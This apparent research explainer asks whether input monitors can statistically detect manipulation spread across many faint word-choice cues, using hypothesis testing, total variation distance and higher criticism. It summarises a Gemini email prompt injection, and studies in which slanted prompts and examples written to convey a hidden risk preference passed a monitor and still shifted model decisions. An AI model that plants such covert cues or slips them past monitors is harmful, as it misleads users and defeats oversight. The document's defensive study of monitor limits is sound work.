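# Can input monitors statistically detect manipulation built from many faint cues?

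## What does it mean to detect manipulation made of many faint cues?

An input monitor is a program that reads text before a language model or a person acts on it, and flags the text if it looks suspicious. Monitors matter most where an AI system reads emails, web pages and documents by strangers, who can write them to steer a reader. The model or person the writer hopes to steer is called the target. The steering may be in a single sentence or spread across many faint cues, which are word choices, framings and emphases that each push the target slightly and look unremarkable alone.

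A 1,000-word product page might compare coffee grinders from four makers, including Bellwood. It describes Bellwood's grinder as "solid" and a rival's grinder of the same weight as "heavy". Bellwood's settings are "precise", while a competitor's are "fiddly". Nobody could call any of the sentences false, and none tells the reader to do anything. A shopping assistant built on a language model could still become somewhat more likely to recommend Bellwood after reading the page.

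*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a better-known and quite different kind of attack, in which an outsider plants malicious instructions in data that a model later retrieves. In the paper's example, a user regularly asks Gemini, Google's model, to summarise and categorise unread emails. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction, and if the attack works, Gemini forwards the user's private emails to the attacker. The attack is possible because current models do not perfectly separate instructions, which they should follow, from data, which they should only read.

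That email contains a passage that doesn't belong there, and deleting it ends the attack. The passage may be hard to find, and Shi and colleagues report that small adaptations to an attack can get past many defences that do well on a fixed set of examples. The grinder page has no such passage, and deleting any one adjective leaves nearly all of the slant.

### A monitor as a statistical test

An example with invented numbers can show what a monitor could do with the grinder page. Suppose the page has 100 places where a writer could use either of two true words, only one of which favours Bellwood, by flattering it or by describing a rival less warmly. Innocent writers use the favourable word half the time, while the slanted page uses it 60% of the time. Suppose also that the choices are independent of one another, although in real writing they won't be.

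The monitor computes a score from the text, here the number of favouring words, and flags the page if the score reaches a threshold. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called this kind of procedure a "rule of behaviour". Following the rule ensures that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", but it does not reveal whether any particular hypothesis is true.

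The threshold for "too often" depends first on the null distribution, which is how the score varies over text that contains no attack. For the grinder page, this is the distribution of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The p-value is the probability that innocent text gives a score at least as extreme as the one observed. A page with 60 favouring words has a p-value of 0.028, because 2.8% of innocent pages score 60 or higher. This is not the probability that the page is innocent, which also depends on how common attacks are.

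Each threshold gives the test a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent texts it flags, and a power, which is the share of attacked texts it flags.

| Flag the page at | False positive rate | Power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 or more favouring words | 13.6% | 82% | 69 points |
| 59 or more | 4.4% | 62% | 58 points |
| 65 or more | 0.2% | 18% | 18 points |

Choosing a row requires a judgment about which error is worse, which mathematics can't settle. Neyman and Pearson recall Laplace's problem of how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner, and whether convicting an innocent man is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The answer depends on the punishment and on the danger of letting the guilty go, so they leave the balance to the investigator. A monitor that blocks pages outright should presumably use a lower row than one that only asks a person to take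 a second look.

### One cue at a time, or all together

The most natural monitor, which inspects each word or sentence and flags the page if any of them looks bad, would not work on the grinder page. Innocent writers choose a favouring word half the time, so a single one has a p-value of 0.5. A monitor that treated one such word as enough evidence would flag 60% of slanted choices and 50% of innocent ones.

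Stronger cues help the method less than one might expect. Suppose every place has a wording that innocent writers use only one time in twenty. An innocent page with 100 independent places will contain about five of these wordings on average, and the chance that it contains at least one is more than 99%. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) repeats the statistician John Tukey's story about a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 of them significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

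The standard fix is to set a stricter threshold for each cue. A monitor that makes 100 separate checks can keep the false positive rate for the whole page at or below 5% by flagging a cue only if its p-value is under 0.0005. But the monitor then ignores any cue with a p-value of 0.05, so a page passes even if all 100 checks give that value.

Pooling works differently because it lets the cues count together. With $n$ places, the slant adds $0.1n$ favouring words on average, while the chance variation in the count has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{n}$. The excess, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

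$$\frac{0.1\,n}{0.5\sqrt{n}} = 0.2\sqrt{n}.$$

For one place this is 0.2, too small to distinguish from chance. For 100 places it is 2, and for 400 places it is 4, which pages without manipulation would almost never reach by chance. The value grows even though each cue stays equally weak, because the pushes all go the same way and add up, whereas chance variations in word choice go both ways and partly cancel.

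Donoho and Jin give a similar example from signals intelligence. Someone uses a small fraction of the radio spectrum for covert communication, so a few frequencies carry slightly more power than they should. The frequencies may change from one period to the next, and no single one ever gives a definite indication. A listener might still hope to detect that covert communication is taking place. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), describes how evidence of this type may be "cumulatively substantial" although it is diffuse and individually very weak.

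Whether pooling succeeds depends on two assumptions in the coin-toss version of the grinder page. The monitor's builder has to know that innocent writers lean Bellwood's way 50% of the time, rather than 55%. The choices also have to be close to independent. If writers who like a product use warm words throughout, innocent pages will vary far more than coin tosses do. If their standard deviation is 10 words instead of 5, an excess of 10 words would not be unusual.

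A plain count also works only if the slant is widespread. If only 10 of the 100 places lean, at the same 60%, the expected excess is one word, too few for a plain count to detect. Statisticians have other ways to pool evidence for these cases, such as higher criticism, which tests whether a text has more small p-values, at any cut-off, than expected by chance.

### The best possible test

Instead of counting favouring words, a monitor could count exclamation marks or have a language model rate the text. Neyman and Pearson showed how well the best possible score could do in one idealised situation.

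Their answer uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a text is under attack than under innocent writing. On the grinder page, each favouring word multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each other word multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A page with 60 favouring words and 40 others has a ratio of $1.2^{60} \times 0.8^{40}$, or about 7.5. With 50 of each, the ratio is about 0.13, so the text is more probable under innocent writing.

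In the modern wording of the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, the theorem is that the likelihood-ratio test is a most powerful test among all those with the same significance level, or false positive rate. Flagging a given text raises the false positive rate by the probability that an innocent writer produces it, and raises the detection rate, or power, by the probability that an attacker does. To detect the most attacks at a fixed false positive rate, a monitor should therefore rank texts by the ratio of the attacker's probability to the innocent writer's, which is the likelihood ratio, and flag them from the top down until it reaches that rate. Any other test with the same false positive rate must swap some texts above the cut-off for texts below it, which lowers the detection rate.

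For the grinder page, each additional favouring word raises the ratio, so the plain count is the best test. If some places had carried a stronger push than others, the best test would weight each place in proportion to the logarithm of its own ratio.

A sensible-looking score that departs from the likelihood ratio can have noticeably less power to detect a change. Neyman and Pearson consider five measurements whose true mean is known and test whether their spread has increased. When the spread has doubled and the false positive rate is 1%, the best test misses the change 42% of the time, while the ordinary sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses it 49% of the time.

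But the tester must know both distributions completely. Neyman and Pearson call a hypothesis "simple" if it fixes the probability of every possible observation, and "composite" if it leaves something open. "An innocent person wrote this page" is highly composite. So is "Somebody slanted it", which leaves open how strongly, in which places and in whose favour. Even for normal distributions, Neyman and Pearson found that tests for a raised mean and a lowered mean need different rejection regions, and that no single region is best for both. Likewise, a monitor tuned to catch praise of Bellwood is the wrong one for catching disparagement. The likelihood ratio is therefore mostly a benchmark for how well a text monitor could do if both distributions were known.

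### How far apart two kinds of text are

The last column of the threshold table showed the gap between power and false positive rate. The largest gap that any test whatever can achieve is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It runs from 0, where the two kinds of text are statistically identical and a monitor may as well toss a coin, to 1, where perfect separation is possible. For a finite set of outcomes there is a direct formula, which the *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) sets beside the largest-gap definition:

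$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{x}\lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert .$$

For one place on the grinder page, the innocent probabilities are both 0.5 and the slanted ones are 0.6 and 0.4. Both differences are 0.1, so half their sum is 0.1. This matches the gap between the 60% power and 50% false positive rate of the earlier test, which flagged every favouring word.

The distance is 0.15 over three places, 0.69 over 100 (the gap in the first row of the table) and about 0.96 over 400. If half of all pages were slanted, the best monitor's overall error rate would be (1 − distance)/2, which is 45% with one place, 16% with 100 and 2% with 400.

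Calculating such sums exactly soon becomes laborious when a text has many parts that each differ slightly and in different ways. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) gives a simple formula, correct up to constant factors, for any finite collection of independent parts. The formula also works when detection is weak, where the squared Hellinger distance, a common substitute, does not determine the answer by itself.

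Total variation distance can also be used to prove that reliable detection is impossible. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) explains how the Neyman-Pearson lemma turns closeness in total variation into a lower bound on the errors of every test. A proof that innocent and slanted pages lie within 0.05 of each other would rule out a useful monitor of any design, because no monitor's detection rate could exceed its false alarm rate by more than five percentage points.

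### Perplexity

Applying this to real text requires probabilities for that text, which language models supply. A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear gives the probability of the whole text.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with a very small model that predicts each word from only the preceding one. The model was built from 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a restaurant-information system in Berkeley. The book's example sentence is "i want english food", and the same calculation can be done for "i want chinese food" from its figures. The surprise at each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability.

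| Token | Probability ("english") | Surprise | Probability ("chinese") | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| want | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| english / chinese | 0.0011 | 6.81 | 0.0065 | 5.04 |
| food | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| end of sentence | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Average surprise | | 2.08 | | 1.71 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise:

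$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

The English sentence scores about 8.0 and the Chinese one about 5.6. Loosely, predicting each token is as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely tokens for the English sentence, and among five or six for the Chinese one.

One harmless word changed the score by almost a third because people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a particular model, so it depends heavily on which model is used. Jurafsky and Martin scored the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with three simple models. Perplexity was 962 for a model that used no context, 170 for one that used the previous word, and 109 for one that used the previous two words.

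The big jump also depends on the sentence being short. The swap added about 1.8 units of surprise in total, which would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token page by only roughly 0.2%, for example from 20 to 20.04.

Perplexity is also limited as a score for faint cues because it uses only half of the likelihood ratio. The ratio compares the text's probability under attack with its probability under innocent writing. Perplexity uses only the second, as approximated by the model. It does not measure which way a word pushes, so it distinguishes "solid" from "heavy" only by how expected each is. The Neyman-Pearson guarantee therefore does not cover perplexity, and only testing can show whether it catches a given attack.

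### Detecting, locating and judging

Suppose the monitor flags a page with 60 favouring words. It has detected that the page as a whole leans further than innocent pages usually do, but it hasn't located the slant in particular words. An innocent writer would have used about 50 favouring words anyway, so only around ten are there because of the slant, and nothing distinguishes those ten from the rest. A reviewer who picks one of the 60 and blames the slant for it will be wrong about five times in six.

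Locating signals is generally harder than detecting that they exist. Donoho and Jin distinguish the conditions in which a test can reliably detect the presence of signals from the narrower conditions in which it can also identify them individually. When signals are both rare and weak, they consider it more reasonable to ask only whether any are present. A monitor that finds a planted command can remove it and pass on the rest of the email, but one that can't locate the cues in the grinder page can only accept the page, reject it or warn the reader.

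Judging whether the cues are hostile is a separate task, and a small p-value is not enough for it. Neyman and Pearson discuss the mathematician Bertrand's example of a group of stars that lie close together in the sky. They agree with him that however improbable the grouping is under chance, the improbability alone is not evidence of another cause. The cues on the grinder page could have several causes other than chance. Bellwood's marketing department may have written the text to sway shopping assistants. A reviewer may have tried all four grinders and liked Bellwood's best. The site may have a cheerful house style and have put Bellwood first.

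If the honest enthusiast and the manipulator choose their words in the same proportions, the total variation distance between their pages is zero, and no monitor given only the page can distinguish them, however long the page is. The evidence would have to come from outside the page: who published it, who paid for it, and how many honest enthusiasts there are for every manipulator.

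## Can faint cues in text change what a model decides?

A slanted page is a threat only if the slant changes what its reader does. In *AI Agent Traps* (2026), Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it can when the reader is an AI agent, a model that browses the web and acts for a user. They sort the ways a web page can misdirect an agent into six types. One of them, semantic manipulation, uses no commands. In the variety closest to the grinder page, an attacker fills a text with emotional or authoritative-sounding phrases, such as "the industry-standard solution", so that a model asked to summarise or compare adopts the slant.

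Franklin and colleagues cite other people's experiments and did none of their own. In one, models' answers to maths problems drifted towards "more" or "less" when the problem used that word, although the logic was the same. In another, models judged identical stories differently when the experimenters changed the author's name. In a third, shopping agents chose less nutritious groceries after reading traumatic stories. Wording and context clearly matter, but each experiment changed one fairly conspicuous thing. Lin and colleagues had come closer to testing faint cues in 2024, when they reported that replacing words in a prompt with synonyms could make a model more likely to mention a particular brand.

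### One sentence in a shop listing

Shopping tasks allow cleaner measurements, because an experimenter can hold two products fixed and add a sentence to one of them. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents built on 17 models two product pages in a simulated online shop and asked them to put the better product in the cart. In two thirds of the main trials, one product had an extra line under its title. The ten lines included "This product is a best seller!" and, to discourage a purchase, a notice that a newer version was available. They ran more than 80,000 trials across all their experiments.

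When the two products had the same price and rating, the extra line moved the choice by roughly 10 to 60 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. The researchers also tested 30 people on pairs that differed in price and rating, and the line moved their choices by 9.9 points. When the models saw these same unequal pairs, which is the fair comparison, only eight of the 17 shifted more than people did. For these sales lines, the results therefore only partly support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more easily swayed than people.

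Much of the effect seems to come from having little else to decide by. OpenAI's o3 shifted by 8 points when the products differed and by 48 when they matched. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, show how extreme this can get. Given two equivalent products, GPT-4o chose the one with an added neutral, factual sentence in nearly every trial. A strong sales claim can hardly do better than that, so the choice rate can't distinguish a feeble cue from a powerful one. Buecheler and colleagues therefore raised the price of the product with the added sentence until GPT-4o chose it only half the time, and took this premium as the sentence's worth. For headphones they found:

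| Sentence added to one product | Premium it offsets |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| A neutral factual sentence | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |

A monitor could pick out the sentences with large effects individually. The mild ones, which are closer to faint cues, offset about 1% of the price, and Buecheler and colleagues treat anything under 3% as too small for their method to resolve in practice. The effects also vary a lot between models. The best-seller sentence offset 12.9% of the price for GPT-4o but only 1.8% for Claude Sonnet.

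Two of their other tests are closer to the grinder page because they changed the wording but not the facts. GPT-4o would accept a 22% higher price for headphones described as kept by "9 out of 10 buyers" than for headphones described as returned by one buyer in ten, which is the same fact. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had no preference. The researchers also tested twelve truthful rewrites of a product description that already contained two sales claims. The premium GPT-4o would accept ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%, a spread of about $7 on a $130 product. This test used only one pair of products, but it directly measured the effect of phrasing when every version is true.

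### Texts that had passed a monitor

No monitor checked the extra sentences before the shopping agents read them. In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026) added a monitor at that step. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, wrote 100 neutral system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Claude Opus 4.7 separately wrote 100 scenarios that each forced a choice between two named options. In one, a hospital has to pick a supplier of patient-record software for the next ten years.

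A third model, GPT-5.4-nano, served as the monitor. It read each of the 10,000 pairings of prompt and scenario three times and judged whether the prompt favoured either option. Shah and colleagues kept only the 6,039 pairings that it rated unbiased all three times. They then measured how often Gemma, after reading a surviving prompt, chose an option it normally disfavoured. They repeated the procedure with Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese open model, in place of Gemma.

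| Share of runs choosing the disfavoured option | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 3% | 11% |
| Random surviving prompt | 15% | 15% |
| Most effective surviving prompt for each option | 58% | 55% |

The rise from 3% to 58% is an average over about 100 disfavoured options, with a different prompt allowed for each. It therefore applies to an attacker who knows which harmless-looking prompt works best on each question. Without that knowledge the effect is much smaller, and for Qwen it nearly disappears. Picking the best of many prompts from 25 runs each could also exaggerate the effect, though probably not by much, since Gemma gave the same answer nearly every time for most pairings of prompt and question.

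In the most striking case, the head of technology at a start-up asks whether to commit to Amazon's or Google's cloud service. Gemma chose Google's in none of 25 runs without one of the surviving prompts, and in all 25 with it. The prompt mentions neither company and mostly describes a warm, patient counsellor, but it also tells the model to favour growth and innovation over playing it safe, which is close to an instruction about how to choose. Models are also supposed to follow system prompts, whereas the grinder page is only data. So this experiment shows that a monitor can miss influential text, but the influence may not have come from many faint cues.

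The screening removed little of the effect. The most effective prompts averaged 63% before screening and 58% after it, while random prompts averaged 17% and 15%. Shah and colleagues also report that the monitor's verdict matched Gemma's actual leaning in only 19.5% of pairings, worse than guessing. That figure understates the monitor's accuracy, because they counted a pairing as biased whenever Gemma chose one option at least 70% of the time, even if it would have done so without the prompt. The monitor was therefore marked wrong on many pairings where it called a prompt neutral and Gemma had a strong preference of its own. The monitor, GPT-5.4-nano, is also a small model and ran with its reasoning switched off, so a better one might have caught more.

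In another experiment, Shah and colleagues gave three of Google's Gemini 3 models ten or twenty worked examples at once, each a harmless question with an answer. The model that wrote the answers was told to convey a taste for risk in sport, finance or medicine without letting it show. A monitor that had been given this aim scored every answer, and the researchers used only those that scored zero, meaning no detectable signal. One answer that passed compared a wildflower to a spark that flares up in a dry field.

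The Gemini models then answered eight open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for. Another model rated the answers from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and the researchers called scores below 30 misaligned. The share of misaligned answers rose from near zero to between 4.6% and 11.8% in nearly every combination of model and subject. Examples that the same writer had produced without the secret orders had almost no effect, so reading examples alone did not cause the change. With 20 answers to each of the eight questions, 4.6% is only about seven answers.

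These examples resemble the grinder page more than the system prompts do. Shah and colleagues think that the influence came mainly from framing, word choice and emphasis, and that a person could recognise the pattern once they knew what it had caused. The monitor had instructions on what to look for and still gave every text a clean score, but it read the texts one at a time, while the target read ten or more together.

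### Persuasion on an unrelated subject

A cue unrelated to the task could also affect an agent's later work. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked agents for an opinion on a controversial subject, such as climate geoengineering, and then argued for the opposite view. Afterwards the agents wrote code or researched an unrelated topic on the web. A comparison group had a neutral conversation with the same number of turns before starting work.

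In the web research, agents that had heard the persuasive argument worked for 96 seconds on average, compared with 61 seconds after the neutral chat, an increase of 56%. They also visited 16.3% more websites. A third group, which had no conversation, worked for 83 seconds and visited about as many websites as the agents that heard the argument, so the neutral chat may have changed the agents' behaviour. The results were also similar whether or not an agent had changed its mind.

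Jeong and colleagues did find an effect when they assigned the agent a position before the task instead of trying to persuade it. Agents assigned belief in a claim made 3.2 searches on average, and agents assigned disbelief made 4.4. An earlier statement can evidently affect unrelated work. But these experiments used open arguments and assigned beliefs rather than faint cues, and changing the number of searches would be of little use to an attacker.

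### Do many cues add up?

Most of these experiments test a single sentence, prompt or argument. The grinder page is dangerous only if dozens of cues, each too weak to matter alone, can together change a model's decision.

The classic argument for this comes from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a linear model, which multiplies each input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone changes each of $n$ inputs by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the output. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the output rises by

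$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert w_i \rvert = \varepsilon\, m\, n .$$

No input changes by more than $\varepsilon$, but the total effect on the output grows with the number of inputs, and a small photograph has more than 100,000. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen. In their best-known example, a network correctly labelled an image of a panda, then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after a change too slight to see.

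This may not carry over to text. A pixel can get very slightly brighter, but a writer either replaces "solid" with "heavy" or doesn't, and a page has at most hundreds of such choices. Cues may also interact. A second compliment might add nothing to the first, or two phrases might work only in combination. Franklin and colleagues describe a largely hypothetical trap that depends on combination, in which harmless-looking fragments become an attack only when a group of agents combines them.

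*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) tested the assumption directly. Its prompts began with irrelevant material and ended with a question that had two permitted answers, such as whether the model preferred the number 5 or 7, or whether it was conscious. The irrelevant material contained 10 to 20 places where the wording could vary. Depending on the experiment, these were the animals in a list, the paraphrase used for each sentence of a story, the typos in the story, or values in a block of technical data.

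They measured each model's answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. A log-odds of 0 means the model is evenly split, and a log-odds of 3 means it gives the first answer about 95% of the time. If cues simply add up, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \beta_i(s_i),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the first answer, $\beta_0$ is the model's starting point, and $\beta_i(s_i)$ is the push from wording $s_i$ in place $i$, whatever the wording elsewhere.

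Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted this equation for 16 open models, using 12,000 randomly assembled prompts for each combination of model, cue type and question. On held-out prompts, it typically explained about three quarters of the variation in the answers, but this ranged from roughly 30% to 99%, so addition is a good first approximation, though a poor one in some cases. Much of the unexplained variation presumably comes from cues interacting, because the researchers read the probabilities directly from the models, which avoids sampling noise.

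In randomly assembled prompts, the pushes mostly cancel. When all the pushes went the same way, the gap between the extreme prompts in the two directions was about ten times the standard deviation among random prompts. This is roughly the gap we would expect if the pushes simply add up. If 20 places in a prompt each push by an amount $b$ in one direction or the other, random prompts have a standard deviation of $b\sqrt{20}$, and the two fully aligned prompts are $40b$ apart, or about nine standard deviations.

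A cue that seems faint to a person can strongly affect a model. In the shortest example, Qwen3-8B read a six-sentence story about a walk and was then asked whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. It answered "yes" 6% of the time with the original story and 99.93% of the time when every sentence was paraphrased. A person would see nothing remarkable in any of the paraphrases, but together they raised the log-odds of a "yes" by about 10. That is 1.7 per sentence, so the average paraphrase multiplied the odds by about five.

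Newer models that reason before they answer were also susceptible. Changing only the list of ten animals before the question took Claude Sonnet 5 from never saying it was conscious to always saying so. Different typos in the story moved GPT-5.6 Terra's share of "yes" answers to the question about harm from 31% to 87%. Cues found on one model often pushed other models in the same direction, especially in the animal lists, so an attacker might not need access to the target model.

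For these commercial models, Boix-Adsera and Tessler picked questions on which the model wasn't already close to certain. This matters because the effect of a given push in log-odds depends on the starting probability. A push of 3 takes an evenly split model to 95%, but if the model starts with 99.9% on the opposite answer, the same push still leaves 98% on that answer. Faint cues should therefore matter most when the options are nearly equal, which fits the much larger effects that Cherep and colleagues found for products with the same price and rating. A shopping assistant comparing four similar grinders may well be in that position, though probably not if it has found a clear winner.

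There is little evidence on more realistic decisions. Buecheler and colleagues tested three sales cues (a popularity claim, an expert's recommendation and a warning of low stock) in all eight combinations. They found no sign that the cues strengthened or weakened one another, but they used only one model and six pairs of products, too few to rule out moderate interactions. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) also varies the number of planted passages, using one, three or five among the ten that an agent retrieves, but these are outright malicious texts, not faint cues.

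None of these experiments tests how dozens of true but slightly slanted word choices affect an agent that has to buy something, and the measurements of single cues are too coarse to predict the combined effect. If twenty phrases were each worth 0.7% of the price, like "A popular choice", and their effects added up, they would offset a 14% price difference. But the pricing method can't distinguish a phrase worth 0.7% from one worth nothing.

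## When can a few weak cues scattered through a long text be detected?

A manipulator may need to slant only a few sentences. In Boix-Adsera and Tessler's shortest example, six paraphrased sentences reversed a model's answer, and a writer could scatter six such sentences through a thousand-sentence document. Six cues in a thousand sentences are too few for the plain count used on the grinder page to detect, and each may be too weak to flag alone. Statisticians have worked out how strong scattered cues must be before any test can detect them, and have found a simple test that, in very long texts, detects them whenever any test could.

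### The rare/weak model

Suppose a monitor divides a text into $n$ units, such as phrases, and scores each one for how far it leans towards some product or conclusion. It scales the scores so that over innocent text they follow the standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In a manipulated text most units are still innocent, but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ are cues, whose scores follow the same bell curve moved up by $\tau$. The monitor has to decide between

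$$H_0: X_i \sim N(0,1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad H_1: X_i \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,1)+\varepsilon\,N(\tau,1),$$

where $X_i$ is the score of unit $i$. The model treats the scores as independent of one another, which scores from real text seldom are.

Donoho and Jin call this the rare/weak model. The cues are rare because $\varepsilon$ is small, and weak because innocent units often score as high as cues do. If $\tau$ is 2, for example, a typical cue scores 2, but about 23 in every 1,000 innocent units score higher by chance.

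To see how the problem changes with the length of the text, Donoho and Jin tie both quantities to $n$:

$$\varepsilon = n^{-\beta}, \qquad \tau = \sqrt{2r\log n}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ measures how rare the cues are. A text contains about $n^{1-\beta}$ cues, so with 1,000 units a $\beta$ of 0.6 means about 16 cues, 0.75 means about 6, and 0.9 means 2. $r$ measures the strength of the cues relative to a threshold of $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which innocent scores rarely exceed. For 1,000 units the threshold is 3.7, and only about one innocent text in ten contains any score above it. When $r$ reaches 1, a typical cue scores as high as the threshold, and a monitor can pick out individual cues.

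The hard cases have $r$ below 1 and $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. At $\beta = 1/2$, the text contains $\sqrt{n}$ cues, or about 32 in 1,000 units. With more cues than that, totaling the scores becomes useful.

### The detection boundary

Yuri Ingster, a Russian statistician, first proved how strong the cues have to be, in work published from 1997. Jin later found the same answer independently, and Donoho and Jin made it widely known in 2004. The required strength is

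$$\rho(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34,\\[2pt] \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1.\end{cases}$$

If $r$ is greater than $\rho(\beta)$, the best test's false positive rate and the share of attacks it misses both shrink to zero as the text gets longer. If $r$ is smaller, the total variation distance between innocent and manipulated texts shrinks to zero instead, and every test ends up doing no better than a coin toss. For a text of 1,000 units the formula gives:

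| Cues in the text | $\beta$ | $r$ on the boundary | Shift each cue needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.18 standard deviations |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 2.54 |

A unit tested alone would have to score above about 3.7, so in principle a monitor can use pooling to detect cues far too weak to flag one by one. This advantage shrinks as the cues become rarer.

Both branches of the formula come from one calculation by Donoho and Jin. Suppose the monitor counts the scores above a cut-off of $\sqrt{2q\log n}$. An innocent unit passes the cut-off with a probability of about $n^{-q}$, if we ignore factors that grow only as fast as powers of $\log n$. The text therefore contains about $n^{1-q}$ innocent scores above the cut-off, and this number varies by chance by about its square root, $n^{(1-q)/2}$. A cue starts $\tau$ higher, so it passes with the larger probability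 $n^{-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}$, provided the cut-off is above $\tau$. Multiplying by the number of cues gives the excess that they add to the count. Measured in units of chance variation, the excess is about

$$n^{\,(1+q)/2-\beta-(\sqrt q-\sqrt r)^2}.$$

When the exponent is positive, the excess outgrows chance as the text gets longer. The monitor should therefore use $q = 4r$, which makes the exponent largest. The exponent is then $r-(\beta-\tfrac12)$, which is positive if $r$ exceeds the first branch, $\beta-\tfrac12$.

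A $q$ of $4r$ puts the best cut-off at $2\tau$, twice the height of a typical cue, although cues are most common around $\tau$. Donoho and Jin describe this as a surprise. The higher cut-off is better because, although it excludes most of the cues, it excludes an even larger share of the innocent units. Donoho and Jin ran a simulation with a million scores, of which 1,000 were cues with a shift of 2.04. In that example, about 500 cues and 21,000 innocent units score above 2.04, and the excess is 3.4 standard deviations. Only about 21 cues and 23 innocent units score above 4.08, and the excess is 4.3 standard deviations.

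This stops helping once the cut-off reaches $\sqrt{2\log n}$, because hardly any innocent scores remain above it. The best cut-off gets there when $r$ is 1/4, which on the boundary corresponds to a $\beta$ of 3/4. For rarer cues the monitor should leave the cut-off at that height, where $q = 1$ and chance variation amounts to about one score. Detection then depends on whether the cues put at least a few scores up there, which requires

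$$1-\beta-(1-\sqrt r)^2>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r>\left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2.$$

In the second branch, where cues are very rare, the best strategy is close to simply checking whether any single unit looks extreme.

So far this only shows that counting works above the boundary. A cleverer test cannot succeed below it, and the reason lies in the likelihood ratio, on which the Neyman-Pearson best test depends. Over innocent texts the ratio has an average of 1 and, while it is small, a variance of about

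$$n\varepsilon^2\left(e^{\tau^2}-1\right)\approx n^{\,1-2\beta+2r}.$$

If $r$ is less than $\beta-\tfrac12$, the variance shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. Nearly every innocent text then has a ratio close to 1, meaning it would be about equally probable under attack, so even the best test does little better than guessing. For $\beta$ above 3/4, most of the variance comes from scores so high that innocent texts almost never contain them. Leaving those scores out of the calculation gives the second branch.

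### Higher criticism

The best cut-off depends on $\tau$, which a monitor does not know. The problem is worse for the likelihood-ratio test, which requires two unknown values, $\beta$ and $r$. Donoho and Jin warn that the test may fail if the values used are wrong.

Their solution starts from Tukey's story of the psychologist with 11 significant results in 250 tests, where chance would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed turning that comparison into a score of its own:

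$$\mathrm{HC}_{0.05}=\frac{\sqrt{250}\,\left(\tfrac{11}{250}-0.05\right)}{\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}}\approx-0.4.$$

The numerator is the share of significant results minus the expected share, and the rest of the formula converts this difference into standard deviations. Tukey suggested that a value of 2 or more would show that the tests as a whole had found something. The psychologist would have needed 20 significant results to reach that value. Tukey named the method higher criticism, a term already used for a school of biblical scholarship.

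A test that uses a single 5% cut-off is poor at detecting rare cues. In a text with 1,000 units, about 50 units without cues have p-values under 0.05, with a standard deviation of about 7. Six cues could add at most six to that count, less than one standard deviation, even if they were all extremely strong. *Asymptotics of higher criticism via Gaussian approximation* (2025) shows more generally that a test that leaves out the smallest cut-offs fails for very rare signals, while one that leaves out the largest loses only a little power.

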